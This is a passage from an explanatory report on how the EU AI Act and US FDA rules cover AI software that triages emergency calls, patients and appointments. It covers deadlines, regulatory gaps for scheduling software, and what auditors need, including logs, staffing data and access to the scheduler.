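The EU's AI Act treats systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients as high-risk, so they are legal but carry extra duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, including these three, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms both dates and adds that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems was ready by that month.

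Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A public ambulance service that installs dispatch software in the summer of 2027 and keeps its design unchanged could have three years before the duties apply.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the list. The Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples that include software that ranks emergency calls, flags life-threatening calls for a human to answer first, or ranks patients in an emergency department. Software that schedules medical appointments falls outside the emergency category. This gap is serious because the delays in Bristol and Phoenix arose in appointment books.

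The gap may be narrower in practice. The Commission's examples for public services include software that decides who gets scarce home-care hours. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) notes that, under the draft, one high-risk module can make an entire combined system high-risk. An agent that both triages emergencies and books follow-ups would then be covered for both jobs. The firm adds that a triage tool that is also a medical device must satisfy both the AI Act and the device rules.

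Some of the duties are directly relevant to neglect. The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the rule that systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. This rule would apply to the clinic whose program learned from its own choices, though its wording fits continuous learning better than yearly retraining by the manufacturer. The article also requires manufacturers to declare a system's accuracy, and the manufacturer of the clinic's program could declare a sensitivity of 100% in good faith.

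Manufacturers will also have to monitor their systems after sale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission must publish guidance and a template for this monitoring by 2 September 2027. If the template required manufacturers to report how long open cases have waited at each rank and which cases left the queue without contact, many omissions would become visible. Police dispatch would still be a problem, because a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes the police's sensitive operational data from this monitoring.

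The Act's rules on logs and incidents are of limited help. Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, which is long enough for most missed emergencies but would have been far too short for interval cancers. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, including deaths, once they establish that the system caused or probably caused them. If someone dies at home after the agent closed their call, the death may go unreported because nobody suspects a connection.

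### What American law requires

In the United States, the main question is whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some tools that support clinicians' decisions, and the FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption on 6 January 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists the condition that exempt software may not analyse medical images, which excludes the radiology devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes another condition, that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't primarily rely on the software.

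An agent that reorders or closes cases by itself would probably fail that second condition, because no clinician reviews its decisions before they take effect. A program that only suggests an urgency level to a nurse might pass, although JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that marketing software for time-critical use can trigger oversight. The exemption matters to auditors because exempt software avoids the FDA's rules both before and after it goes on sale, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Under the European draft, by contrast, adding a clinician's review does not remove a system from the high-risk class.

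The Cures Act also exempts administrative software, including appointment scheduling tools, so the United States has much the same gap as Europe. The FDA has no authority over police dispatch.

Even for devices that need clearance, the evidence mostly concerns the patients the software moves up. The FDA's regulation for radiology triage software requires manufacturers to show that the software triages effectively, and gives a shorter time to review for prioritised images as an example. It does not require them to measure the delay for everyone else. A manufacturer could therefore comply without discovering the longer waits that Mastrianni and colleagues predicted for patients with subarachnoid bleeds.

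### What an auditor needs to see

Documents about accuracy would not be enough for any of these audits. An auditor needs:

- the intake log and every later score, move, closure and attempted closure
- staffing and service times, without which a replay is impossible
- a copy of the scheduler in the exact version that was running, to test paired records
- permission to enter test cases, contact patients and link their cases to deaths and admissions
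- logs that the service keeps for longer than the harm takes to appear

Under the amended AI Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain information and documents kept under the Act, if necessary by having the market regulator request them from the manufacturer or the hospital. This helps only if somebody recorded the relevant waits. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It can order companies to retain data and give access to their systems, and it can appoint independent auditors. But these powers mainly cover systems where the same company, or group of companies, built both the system and the general-purpose model it uses. If a hospital buys an agent from a small firm that uses another company's model, national authorities still supervise it.

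A hospital or police force can write this access into the contract without waiting for any of them. It should be able to do so most easily before it buys a scheduler, when the vendor has the most reason to agree.
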